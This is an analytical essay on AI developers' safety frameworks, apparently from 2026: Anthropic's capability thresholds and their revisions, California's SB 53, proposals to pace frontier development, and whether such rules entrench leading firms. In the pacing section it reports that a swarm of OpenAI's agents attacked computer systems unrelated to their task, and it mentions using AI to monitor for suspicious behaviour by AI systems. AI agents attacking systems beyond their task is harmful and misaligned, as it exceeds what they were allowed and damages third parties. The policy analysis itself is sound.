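When German banks assessed the risk of their own loans, a regulator still decided how much capital each level of risk required. An AI developer that writes a safety framework sets the requirements as well as assessing the risk. It names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, judges whether a model has reached it, and chooses the safeguards that then apply. It can also change any of this later. The framework is a private checkpoint, and unless a law provides otherwise, the developer decides whether it may proceed.

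Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that reaching these thresholds commits the company to screening conversations with filters, limiting access and tightening security, whatever its competitors do.

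For the next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had experts work through research scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what score would have reversed it. Without such a number, the developer can wait for the results before deciding what counts as crossing the threshold.

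OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow the same steps. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its tests have lower alert levels, meant to give warning before a model reaches a threshold.

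The three companies differ most over AI that does AI research:

| Framework | Threshold for AI research | What the company does after crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress, or a model could replace all the company's researchers and engineers | Pursues the relevant goals on its public roadmap |
| OpenAI, Critical level | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
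| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially sped up progress, or could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams | Tightens security and reviews the safety case before large-scale internal use |

OpenAI promises the most drastic response, but only at a fivefold speed-up, whereas Anthropic's threshold is twofold. Crossing Anthropic's threshold doesn't require the company to stop anything. A developer that controls both the threshold and the consequence can limit how much its framework is likely to constrain it, either by setting the threshold high or by keeping the consequence mild. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change.

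### Eight versions of one policy

Anthropic keeps a public record of revisions to its policy, which makes the changes easy to follow. The record lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of which came out within about three months in 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

After the first year, Anthropic checked its own compliance and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but it also shows that Anthropic could extend its own deadline after missing it.

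In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it reduced the company's own requirements eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model subject to them.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research more than once. In 2025 it set the threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that line, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the entire policy. Under the current version, the threshold is met if a model can replace all of the company's researchers and engineers, or if AI doubles the pace of progress.

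Anthropic more likely changed the threshold because the old one had become very hard to apply with any confidence than because it wanted to avoid crossing it. The sequence of events looks like avoidance, but Anthropic had little to gain from that. Crossing the old threshold would have required it to explain how it was containing the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised a similar report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its decision.

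The rewrite did weaken a larger promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Zinner quotes Anthropic as writing of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

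Anthropic has also given up a little control. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust can generally elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for the company's first public sale of shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

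### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic counts a doubling when a year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at a baseline rate, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. The policy also applies if the company expects a doubling but hasn't yet measured one. When Anthropic published this threshold in February 2026, readers noticed that it could refer either to faster progress in AI or to more productive researchers. Anthropic revised it in April to specify faster progress.

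The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale of capability and now gain 20, twice the past rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, the evaluator that studied Anthropic's research, tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If so, AI explains 8 of the 10 extra points, and models would have gained 12 points a year without it. The current pace is only about 1.7 times that baseline. Anthropic's policy refers to both baselines: the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without significant help from AI, and the progress it would expect without such help.

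Anthropic and METR made a series of judgements about the pace of research in the second half of 2026:

| Date | Document | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Prospectus | No current model exceeds the threshold |
| 2 November | First amendment | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as before |
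| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met it, judging by future models and its overall rate of progress |

The August statement is the hardest to defend. In the private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the central estimate was just below 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Readers of the public report could not have known that the estimate was so close to the threshold.

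Anthropic may still have been right that it had not crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models were already over it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models were not over the threshold. METR's later estimate, in which 2 would be a doubling, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Uncertainty that wide makes it practically impossible to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, although the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

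Zinner notes that the documents of 9 and 10 November can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other, because the system card is about one model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading. METR tested an early version of the model in September and found it a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026). That supports the system card on whether the model could replace the staff, but doesn't settle whether the pace had doubled. Mowshowitz objects to the card's conclusion about the pace because METR had published its estimate only days before.

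Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. Benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done, and the company conceded in its November filings that it had once noticed one only afterwards. A threshold based on measured results could therefore trigger safeguards too late. But outsiders can check measurements more easily than forecasts. Forecasts for future models were among the evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish, and the company hasn't disclosed in the filing which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

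Anthropic's response was modest. It wrote that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Its plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic assessments of how its models behave under adversarial testing.

Anthropic had already completed one of the related roadmap goals. In February it had promised to build a way to break its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as effectively as the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with those outsiders and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. The goal was substantive, and the company had been only moderately confident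 of achieving it. But Anthropic itself set the goal, judged whether it had been met and removed it from the list.

When Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, it had little to gain from an evasive reading, because the threshold required no wait or halt and some of the work it called for was already done. The declaration therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would do at an expensive checkpoint, like the one that added $381 million to the developer's costs in the worked example.

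Anthropic made the declaration in the prospectus for an offering of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, worth roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. US securities law makes a company liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, so leaving out a known risk could have been expensive. Investors might also welcome the news, because on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A higher reading for this threshold may therefore have been good for business. Investors would probably have reacted quite differently to a finding that the company had to stop training.

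### A legal duty to follow one's own policy

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. If a developer breaks its own rules or makes a misleading statement about them, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

This makes it riskier to leave a strict promise on the website while quietly ignoring it. The fine is too small to matter much. In the worked example, the developer would save $381 million by ignoring its checkpoint, so the state would have to prove more than 381 violations before fines alone made compliance cheaper. Most of the deterrence has to come from bad publicity, the loss of staff and customers, and other lawsuits.

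A legal duty to keep promises can also make companies promise less. Suppose a developer is considering promising to wait 60 days if its next model reaches a certain dangerous capability. The wait would cost $300 million, and there is an even chance that the model will reach that capability. If the developer can ignore the promise later, making it costs almost nothing and any goodwill it brings is a gain. If the developer expects to have to keep it, the promise costs $150 million on average, so the developer will make it only if the goodwill is worth more than that. Otherwise it's safer to promise "appropriate measures", because hardly any conduct would breach that promise.

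California's law does little to prevent this. It requires developers to cover certain subjects, including how they define and assess their thresholds, but it sets no minimum for the thresholds or the safeguards. A developer that sometimes misses its own high standard therefore breaks the law, while one that always meets a low standard complies fully. Illinois has added audits of whether developers follow their own policies, so an auditor would also give the developer with the low standard the better report.

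On the other hand, a binding promise is more believable than a voluntary one, so it may earn more goodwill from customers and potential employees. The promise also isn't fully binding, because a developer can revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The developer in the example could promise the 60-day wait, see that its model was about to reach the threshold, and openly shorten the wait to 10 days. This makes strict promises less risky for companies to write but less useful to everyone else.

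A company can also divide its promises between documents. Anthropic tests its models against both its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It explains in the former that the policy may serve some regulatory requirements but concentrates on the catastrophic risks the company considers most important. Developers have ordinary reasons to keep a legal document separate from a policy that changes every few months. But a developer could also use the separation to confine its legal duties to a cautious document and put its more ambitious aims in one it might not be legally required to follow.

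Anthropic retreated from firm commitments less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic's stated reason, that it can't take the strictest measures alone, would apply without any statute.

Developers can reply that a rule they are free to rewrite keeps up with the technology. A commentary in Lawfare warns that the definitions in state and federal bills may not fit future models, which are likely to differ significantly from today's. Anthropic's record gives the developers' argument some support, since the company took less than six weeks to clear up the ambiguity about doubling, and a legislature usually takes longer to amend a statute.

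Regulators can also hold the power to revise a rule quickly. The European Commission, for example, can already change its computing threshold without new legislation. A developer's own revisions would be less suspect if each applied only to models it had not yet begun training.

### Waits, common limits and an accord

In the autumn of 2026, some developers began to ask for checkpoints that would bind all of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for *pacing*, or deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models advance. The first was that AI had been progressing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and a similar attack by a more capable swarm might be catastrophic.

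He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and finally try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in the evaluators. Mowshowitz understood the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would do the rest only if the whole industry did.

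By the end of November Anthropic had gone slightly further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for the developer's own AI research. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed that the company had delayed training.

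If each day of waiting cost $5 million, as in the worked example, 14 days would cost $70 million and 60 days $300 million. On those figures, Anthropic is willing to bear $70 million alone, but it will bear at least another $230 million only if its rivals have to do the same, as one would expect of a company that takes the risk seriously but fears falling behind.

The longer wait might still achieve less than Amodei hopes. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the waits to a forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with their best existing AI model, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but the 60-day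 wait would add only about four months. The estimate depends on one speculative forecasting model and doesn't count what testers might find during the wait. Still, it suggests that a wait is more useful for inspecting a new AI model than for slowing development.

Amodei's plan would take most of the control of the threshold away from developers. He prefers thresholds based on capability, with an agency in charge of them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for official powers to stop or discourage the release of models that carry a serious danger of catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states could go beyond. Congress would then not have the only say over how strict the rules are.

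OpenAI's proposal leaves more decisions to the companies. Under the common limits that Pachocki suggests, they would have to agree on where the limits lie and on when they understood their models well enough to exceed them. The second agreement may be harder, because by then a company that expects to lead would gain from an early finding that the models are understood well enough. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult and would need government support.

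The September accord, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is less demanding. It leaves oversight to the companies and the auditors they hire, though Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

None of these proposals is a finished set of rules, so the table shows where each power would most naturally fall:

| Proposal | Choosing the measure and level | Taking the reading | Interpreting it | Revising the rule |
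|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Congress and an agency | Developer, with evaluators inside the company | Agency | Congress and the agency |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14 days | Anthropic | Anthropic, with evaluators inside the company | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's common limits | Developers together | Each developer, unless they appoint someone else | Developers together | Developers together |
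| White House Accord | Each developer | Each developer and the auditors it hires | Each developer | Each developer, for its own thresholds |

A voluntary promise could gain some legal force under California's SB 53. If a large developer wrote the 14-day wait or the accord's audits into the framework it publishes under that law, it would have to comply until it revised the framework. A company that intends to keep the promise would lose little by including it, so the frameworks will be worth checking for these commitments once the auditors are in place.

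## When a threshold protects established firms

Anthropic will wait 14 days voluntarily, but it wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. It could hold this position because it fears falling behind or because it wants to hold its rivals back. A rule that costs a firm money can still raise its profits if it costs competitors more, and economists have two long-standing explanations of how this happens.

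### Why a firm might want to be regulated

The better-known account is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly serves their interests. Existing firms tend to prefer a rule that limits entry over a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it.

At the time, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate licences, yet the number of licensed carriers had been falling for decades while freight grew. One of Stigler's examples is a threshold that depended on whether a truck competed with trains. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with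 the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

Stigler compared truck weight limits in 48 states and found that they were higher where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. They were also higher where farms owned more trucks and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheeled trucks.

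A critique in ProMarket calls this evidence thin, because Stigler used only basic regressions and admitted that his data were crude. It adds that the United States abolished much of its regulation of trucking and airlines soon afterwards, which is hard to explain if those industries controlled the rules. Stigler himself thought that politics gave small firms more weight than the market did. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%.

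Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how a firm can gain from a rule even if no rival leaves the market. They start with one large firm and many small ones. A rule raises everyone's costs, the small firms produce less, and the price goes up. The large firm profits if the price rises by more than its average cost. It doesn't have to give up profit first, as it would in a price war, and a mandatory product standard may cost it almost nothing if it already meets the standard.

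Their model also shows how far the price will rise. If the large firm keeps its output the same, then

price rise = *m* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) · *f*))

Here *m* is the increase in the rivals' cost of supplying one more unit, and *s* is the large firm's market share. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and *f* is the percentage by which the rivals expand their output. Suppose the large firm has 60% of the market, *e* is 1 and *f* is 2.5. The price then rises by half of *m*. A rule that adds $2 to the rivals' cost per unit raises the price by $1, so the large firm gains if the rule adds less than $1 to its own cost per unit.

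Safety testing works a little differently, because a test costs the same however many customers use the model. It therefore raises prices only if it drives some rivals out or keeps others from entering. A developer with $50 billion in revenue and $60 million in testing costs would come out ahead if its prices rose by more than 0.12%. If a competitor's departure let it charge 0.2% more without losing sales, it would take in another $100 million, leaving a gain of $40 million after testing costs.

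Neither theory establishes whether such a rule is bad. Salop and Scheffman count only profits and customers' gains or losses, so if a checkpoint reduced expected harm to third parties by $400 million, their analysis would include its cost but not that benefit.

### Who pays at each level

Suppose a checkpoint costs every company it covers $60 million a year for testers, auditors and security staff. The burden then depends on the company's size, and the threshold determines which companies bear it:

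| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Threshold at $100 million | Threshold at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.12% | Pays | Pays |
| $5 billion | 1.2% | Pays | Pays |
| $500 million | 12% | Pays | Exempt |

With a threshold of $100 million, the smallest company pays 100 times the share of revenue that the largest pays. That cost could easily equal its whole profit. A threshold of $1 billion reverses the advantage, because the smallest company pays nothing while its two larger competitors pay.

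A company loses the exemption when it grows past the threshold. Crossing at $1 billion in revenue costs 6% of that revenue, while crossing at $10 billion would cost only 0.6%, so a high threshold is also easier to cross. Legislators can make the change less abrupt by adding duties gradually as companies grow. US bank regulators did this in 2019, when they replaced a single category for banks above $50 billion in assets with four. Siedlarek and Wang found in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* that fewer banks then bunched just below $50 billion.

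A threshold based on computing power instead of revenue can apply to a start-up that has sold nothing. But a start-up training a frontier model has already raised a lot of money. If the training costs $2 billion, a $60 million checkpoint adds 3%, which is unlikely to decide whether anyone enters the market. The high cost of chips protects the leading developers far more than that checkpoint would.

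Some requirements burden a company because of how it does business, whatever its size. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can routinely screen users' conversations, but one that publishes its model's weights can't screen the conversations of people running their own copies. The capture charge is strongest here. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects to Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. It compares the effect on openly published models to letting drug companies design an approval process so onerous that no generic drug could pass it. The comparison works only if openly published models are as safe as the others, as generic drugs are supposed to be. If nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its release, a stricter test for that model may be justified even though the test favours companies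 that keep their weights private.

### A leader six months ahead

A compulsory wait can preserve a leader's advantage, reduce it or make it much larger. Suppose the leading developer finishes a model on 1 January and its closest follower will finish an equally capable one on 1 July. While customers have no comparable model to buy, the leader earns an extra $5 million a day, or about $150 million a month.

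| Rule | Leader's release | Follower's release | Time alone on the market | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | January | July | 6 months | $900 million |
| 90-day wait for every model this capable | April | October | 6 months | $900 million |
| 90-day wait only for models beyond the existing frontier | April | July | 3 months | $450 million |
| One-year freeze on training that spares finished models | January | July of the next year | 18 months | $2.7 billion |

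If every developer has to wait, all releases move back three months and the gap between them stays the same. If only models beyond the existing frontier have to wait, the follower is exempt, because its July model is no more capable than the one the leader has been selling since April. This halves the leader's advantage. Under the freeze, the follower has to stop work in January, six months before finishing, and can't resume for a year, while the leader keeps selling a model that nobody else may build.

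A freeze can also help the follower. If the rule let anyone train a model up to the level of the best existing one, the follower would catch up in July, and the leader could not move ahead again until the freeze ended. The leader would then have no lead for the second half of the year, whereas the other freeze, which might be worded almost identically, would triple the time it spends alone in the lead.

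The same wait is also harder for some firms to afford. A start-up that spends $2 million a day on staff and chips needs another $180 million to survive a 90-day wait without sales, and its investors may not provide it. The two release dates would stay six months apart only if the follower survived the wait.

Amodei's proposed wait would delay a developer's use of a new frontier model in its own AI research, so it would affect the developer's lead in research more than in sales. The effect depends on how "frontier" is defined. If it means above some fixed level of capability, the rule works much like a wait that applies to every developer, and it preserves Anthropic's position. If it means more capable than anything already in use, the rule holds back whichever developer is ahead. A leading company that argued for the second definition would be giving up some of its advantage.

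### Website suppliers and banks

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law, applies to companies of every size, so it resembles a checkpoint with a very low threshold. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how it affected the suppliers that websites use for advertising, audience measurement and similar services. These suppliers process visitors' personal data, and a website that used them carelessly risked a fine of up to 4% of its global revenue. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, posing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site connected to.

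One week after enforcement began on 25 May, the average site was using about 15% fewer suppliers. Small suppliers suffered most. Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. The index adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so four equal firms would score 2,500 and a monopoly 10,000. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase, and concentration among all other suppliers fell by 6%. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one dropped only one of them, it kept Google's 99% of the time.

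The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, when sites were using about as many suppliers as before and concentration was back to its old level. In advertising, which regulators had examined most closely, concentration was still 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about these later figures because the industry was changing anyway and they had no comparable group of websites outside the law's reach. Regulators also issued few fines that year, so the websites may have stopped worrying. The study measured market shares, not prices, and even at the concentration peak of 171, the market had a great many suppliers.

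Its most useful finding for AI is that small suppliers lost business because their customers dropped them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the customers trusted large suppliers to have better products or to comply better with the law. A hospital choosing an AI model under a new safety law might likewise pick a famous developer as a precaution. That developer would benefit even if it had opposed the law. Exempting small developers might make the hospital even less likely to choose them, since it could take the exemption to mean that nobody had checked their models.

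Bank regulation shows what happens when a rule spares small firms. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra requirements on US banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and more again above $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, estimated the cost from the number of banks that stayed just below each line. It came to 0.41% of yearly profits at the lower threshold and a further 0.11% at the higher one, or about $4 million a year for a bank with $50 billion. They then simulated the banking industry with and without the act:

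| Size of bank | Change in yearly profit per bank | Change in share of all bank assets |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10 billion | +0.07% | −0.06% |
| $10 billion to $50 billion | −0.40% | −0.22% |
| Above $50 billion | −1.27% | +0.02% |

The biggest banks faced the strictest rules but gained a little market share, because medium-sized banks shrank to avoid the thresholds and fewer new banks opened. The total number of banks fell by 0.18%. New banks start far below $10 billion, but their founders hope to grow, and the rules made growth less profitable. The same could happen in AI, where investors back start-ups in the hope that they will grow large. Exempting small companies would not fully solve this, because a start-up would lose the exemption once it grew past the threshold.

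All of these effects are tiny, and they come from a simulation that leaves out nonbank lenders. Their size matters less than the fact that the largest banks gained market share but lost more profit than anyone else. By Salop and Scheffman's test, those banks had no reason to want the act. Anyone who accuses a large AI developer of wanting a rule for its own benefit has to show that the rule would raise its profits, and a forecast of a larger market share is not enough.

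Alvero and colleagues also compared their estimate with a survey of ten banks, in which the banks put the act's cost at 9.9% of profits, about nineteen times the 0.52% that banks' behaviour implied. A company's account of a rule's effects can therefore be unreliable whether the company opposes the rule or supports it.

### The quarrel over pacing

The accusation that Anthropic wants to regulate its competitors predates the pacing proposal. In June 2026, when Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Amodei's September essay drew much sharper attacks.

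In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the most developed case that a threshold can protect established firms. Karpf believes that Amodei's fears are genuine, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and that every one of its proposals would benefit it. Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already carries out, which is close to Salop and Scheffman's example of a standard that costs the leading firm almost nothing. Karpf also doubts that the embedded evaluators would be independent. If they earn much less than the engineers they work beside, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and if Anthropic's backers pay them as much as the engineers, they will depend on the people they are supposed to check. He would rather have the government enforce the law aggressively and hold companies liable.

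Officials were blunter, as Wright (2026) reports in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*. David Sacks wrote that companies would appear to be blackmailing the public if they say their technology could kill everyone but will slow down only once they get the rules they prefer. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for an exemption from antitrust law. Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner, accused AI companies of using fear to justify a cartel.

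Capture, cartels and Sacks's complaint are different charges. Capture harms the companies that a rule keeps out. A cartel is an agreement among rivals to compete less, which harms their customers. Sacks is asking why people who believe in the danger don't stop. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone loses its place to a less careful one, but this answer also suits a company that would rather continue.

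Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini took the cartel charge to a federal court in California on 18 September. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of all subscribers, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which leaves subscribers with less for their money. Their main evidence is Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, and the public endorsements it received the same day from the heads of the other three companies' AI work.

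Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the complaint traces the coordination to July, when senior staff at several companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The subscribers object to a private agreement that replaces each company's own responsibility, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

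Praising a competitor's essay is different from agreeing to delay a product, and the July statement asked governments to support a global slowdown, a request the subscribers accept as legitimate. Their case would be stronger if they found private promises about release dates. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies need not wait for one. Wright reports that OpenAI had by then been working with Anthropic and Google on safety risks for several weeks. Whether that was lawful depends on what they discussed.

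The subscribers' distinction between lobbying and private agreement makes sense in antitrust law, but it does little to prevent capture. Stigler thought an official licence kept newcomers out far better than private schemes did. If four leading developers privately agree to wait 90 days, a fifth that didn't sign can use the time to catch up, which makes the agreement hard to sustain. A law that makes all five wait removes this threat. Lobbying for such a law is legal, and it protects a lead more reliably than a private agreement.

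One good reply from Amodei's defenders is that rules limited to the frontier bind the leading companies, so they would be a strange way to suppress small competitors. As Lawfare notes, Amodei has repeatedly argued that regulation should spare young companies that are not at the frontier. This answers the charge that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups with paperwork. It is a weaker answer for a company just behind the leaders, because the rules would cover that company as soon as it caught up, and a wait imposed on everyone would then delay it just when it could start to compete.

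The other reply is that Anthropic is also constrained by its own limits. It adopted its 14-day wait, delayed some training and invited evaluators in before any law required this. Its main rivals also welcomed the proposal, and *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Their support suggests that they don't expect the plan to weaken them, but it fits equally well with a plan that helps all the leaders against everyone else. That possibility seems to have worried Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who backed independent evaluators but insisted that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities".

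### Telling concern from self-interest

A company's statements about its motives are weak evidence, because a cynical company would make the same ones. Better evidence is how it chooses between rules that are about equally safe but differ in which companies they burden. A leading company that cared only about profit would like a freeze that spared its finished models, accept a wait for everyone, and resist a wait that applied only beyond the existing frontier. Anthropic's support for a computing threshold of 10^25 operations counts in its favour, because the company expects that change to affect it more than it affects most of its rivals.

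Costs that a company accepts voluntarily are also evidence of its sincerity, provided they are large. The 14-day wait costs $70 million on the earlier figures. Anthropic was preparing to sell roughly $60 billion of shares at the time, so a reputation for caution would recover that cost if it raised the share price by about 0.12%. The wait is therefore consistent with both sincere caution and marketing. A delay that cost several billion dollars and did not appeal to investors would be much harder to explain as marketing.

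Consistency over time is another test, because a company's interests change with its position in the race. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, and that it makes sense now. Anthropic was behind in 2023 and is ahead today, so a critic could attribute the change to self-interest. But the best-known proposal of 2023, a six-month pause on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, would have let Anthropic catch up, so a purely self-interested Anthropic should have liked it. Better evidence will come if Anthropic loses its lead and has to decide whether it still wants everyone to slow down.

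Legislators could also test whether large developers support a rule for safety or for protection from competitors by offering to pay for small developers' safety testing out of a levy on large ones. The models would be tested just as thoroughly, but the large developers would lose any advantage from their rivals' costs. A company that wanted only safety would have little reason to object beyond the size of the levy, while one that wanted protection would lose most of its reason to support the rule, and its lobbyists would probably start raising technical objections.

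A proposal can entrench the company that made it even if no one intends it to, so even perfect evidence of good faith would not rule this out. A developer tends to recommend the precautions it knows, which are the ones it has already paid for. If those become required, its competitors must hire the staff and build the systems from nothing, or abandon a different approach to safety that might have worked as well.

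A developer's sincere concern for safety can strengthen the effect. Amodei describes Anthropic's purpose as showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and he says coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the people at the most careful company believe the world is safer with their company in the lead, they have a moral as well as a financial reason to prefer rules that keep it there. They may be right about the risk, but a competitor that believes the same about itself cannot prove it while another company leads.

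A rule may be worth having even if it somewhat entrenches established firms. In the worked example, making the $20 billion developer spend $161 million more on safety prevented $400 million of expected harm. If the rule also let a larger rival raise its prices and collect another $100 million from customers, the total of $261 million would still be less than the harm prevented. If the rule prevented only $200 million of harm, it would be worthwhile without the higher prices, but with them it would be a net loss for everybody except the rival.

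### Does liability favour large firms too?

Critics such as Karpf prefer liability partly because companies can't design it to suit themselves. Wright reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build". But lawsuits also cost small companies proportionately more, and no revenue threshold exempts them. If defending a major case costs $20 million, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 4% for one with $500 million, and the smaller company has to pay even if it wins.

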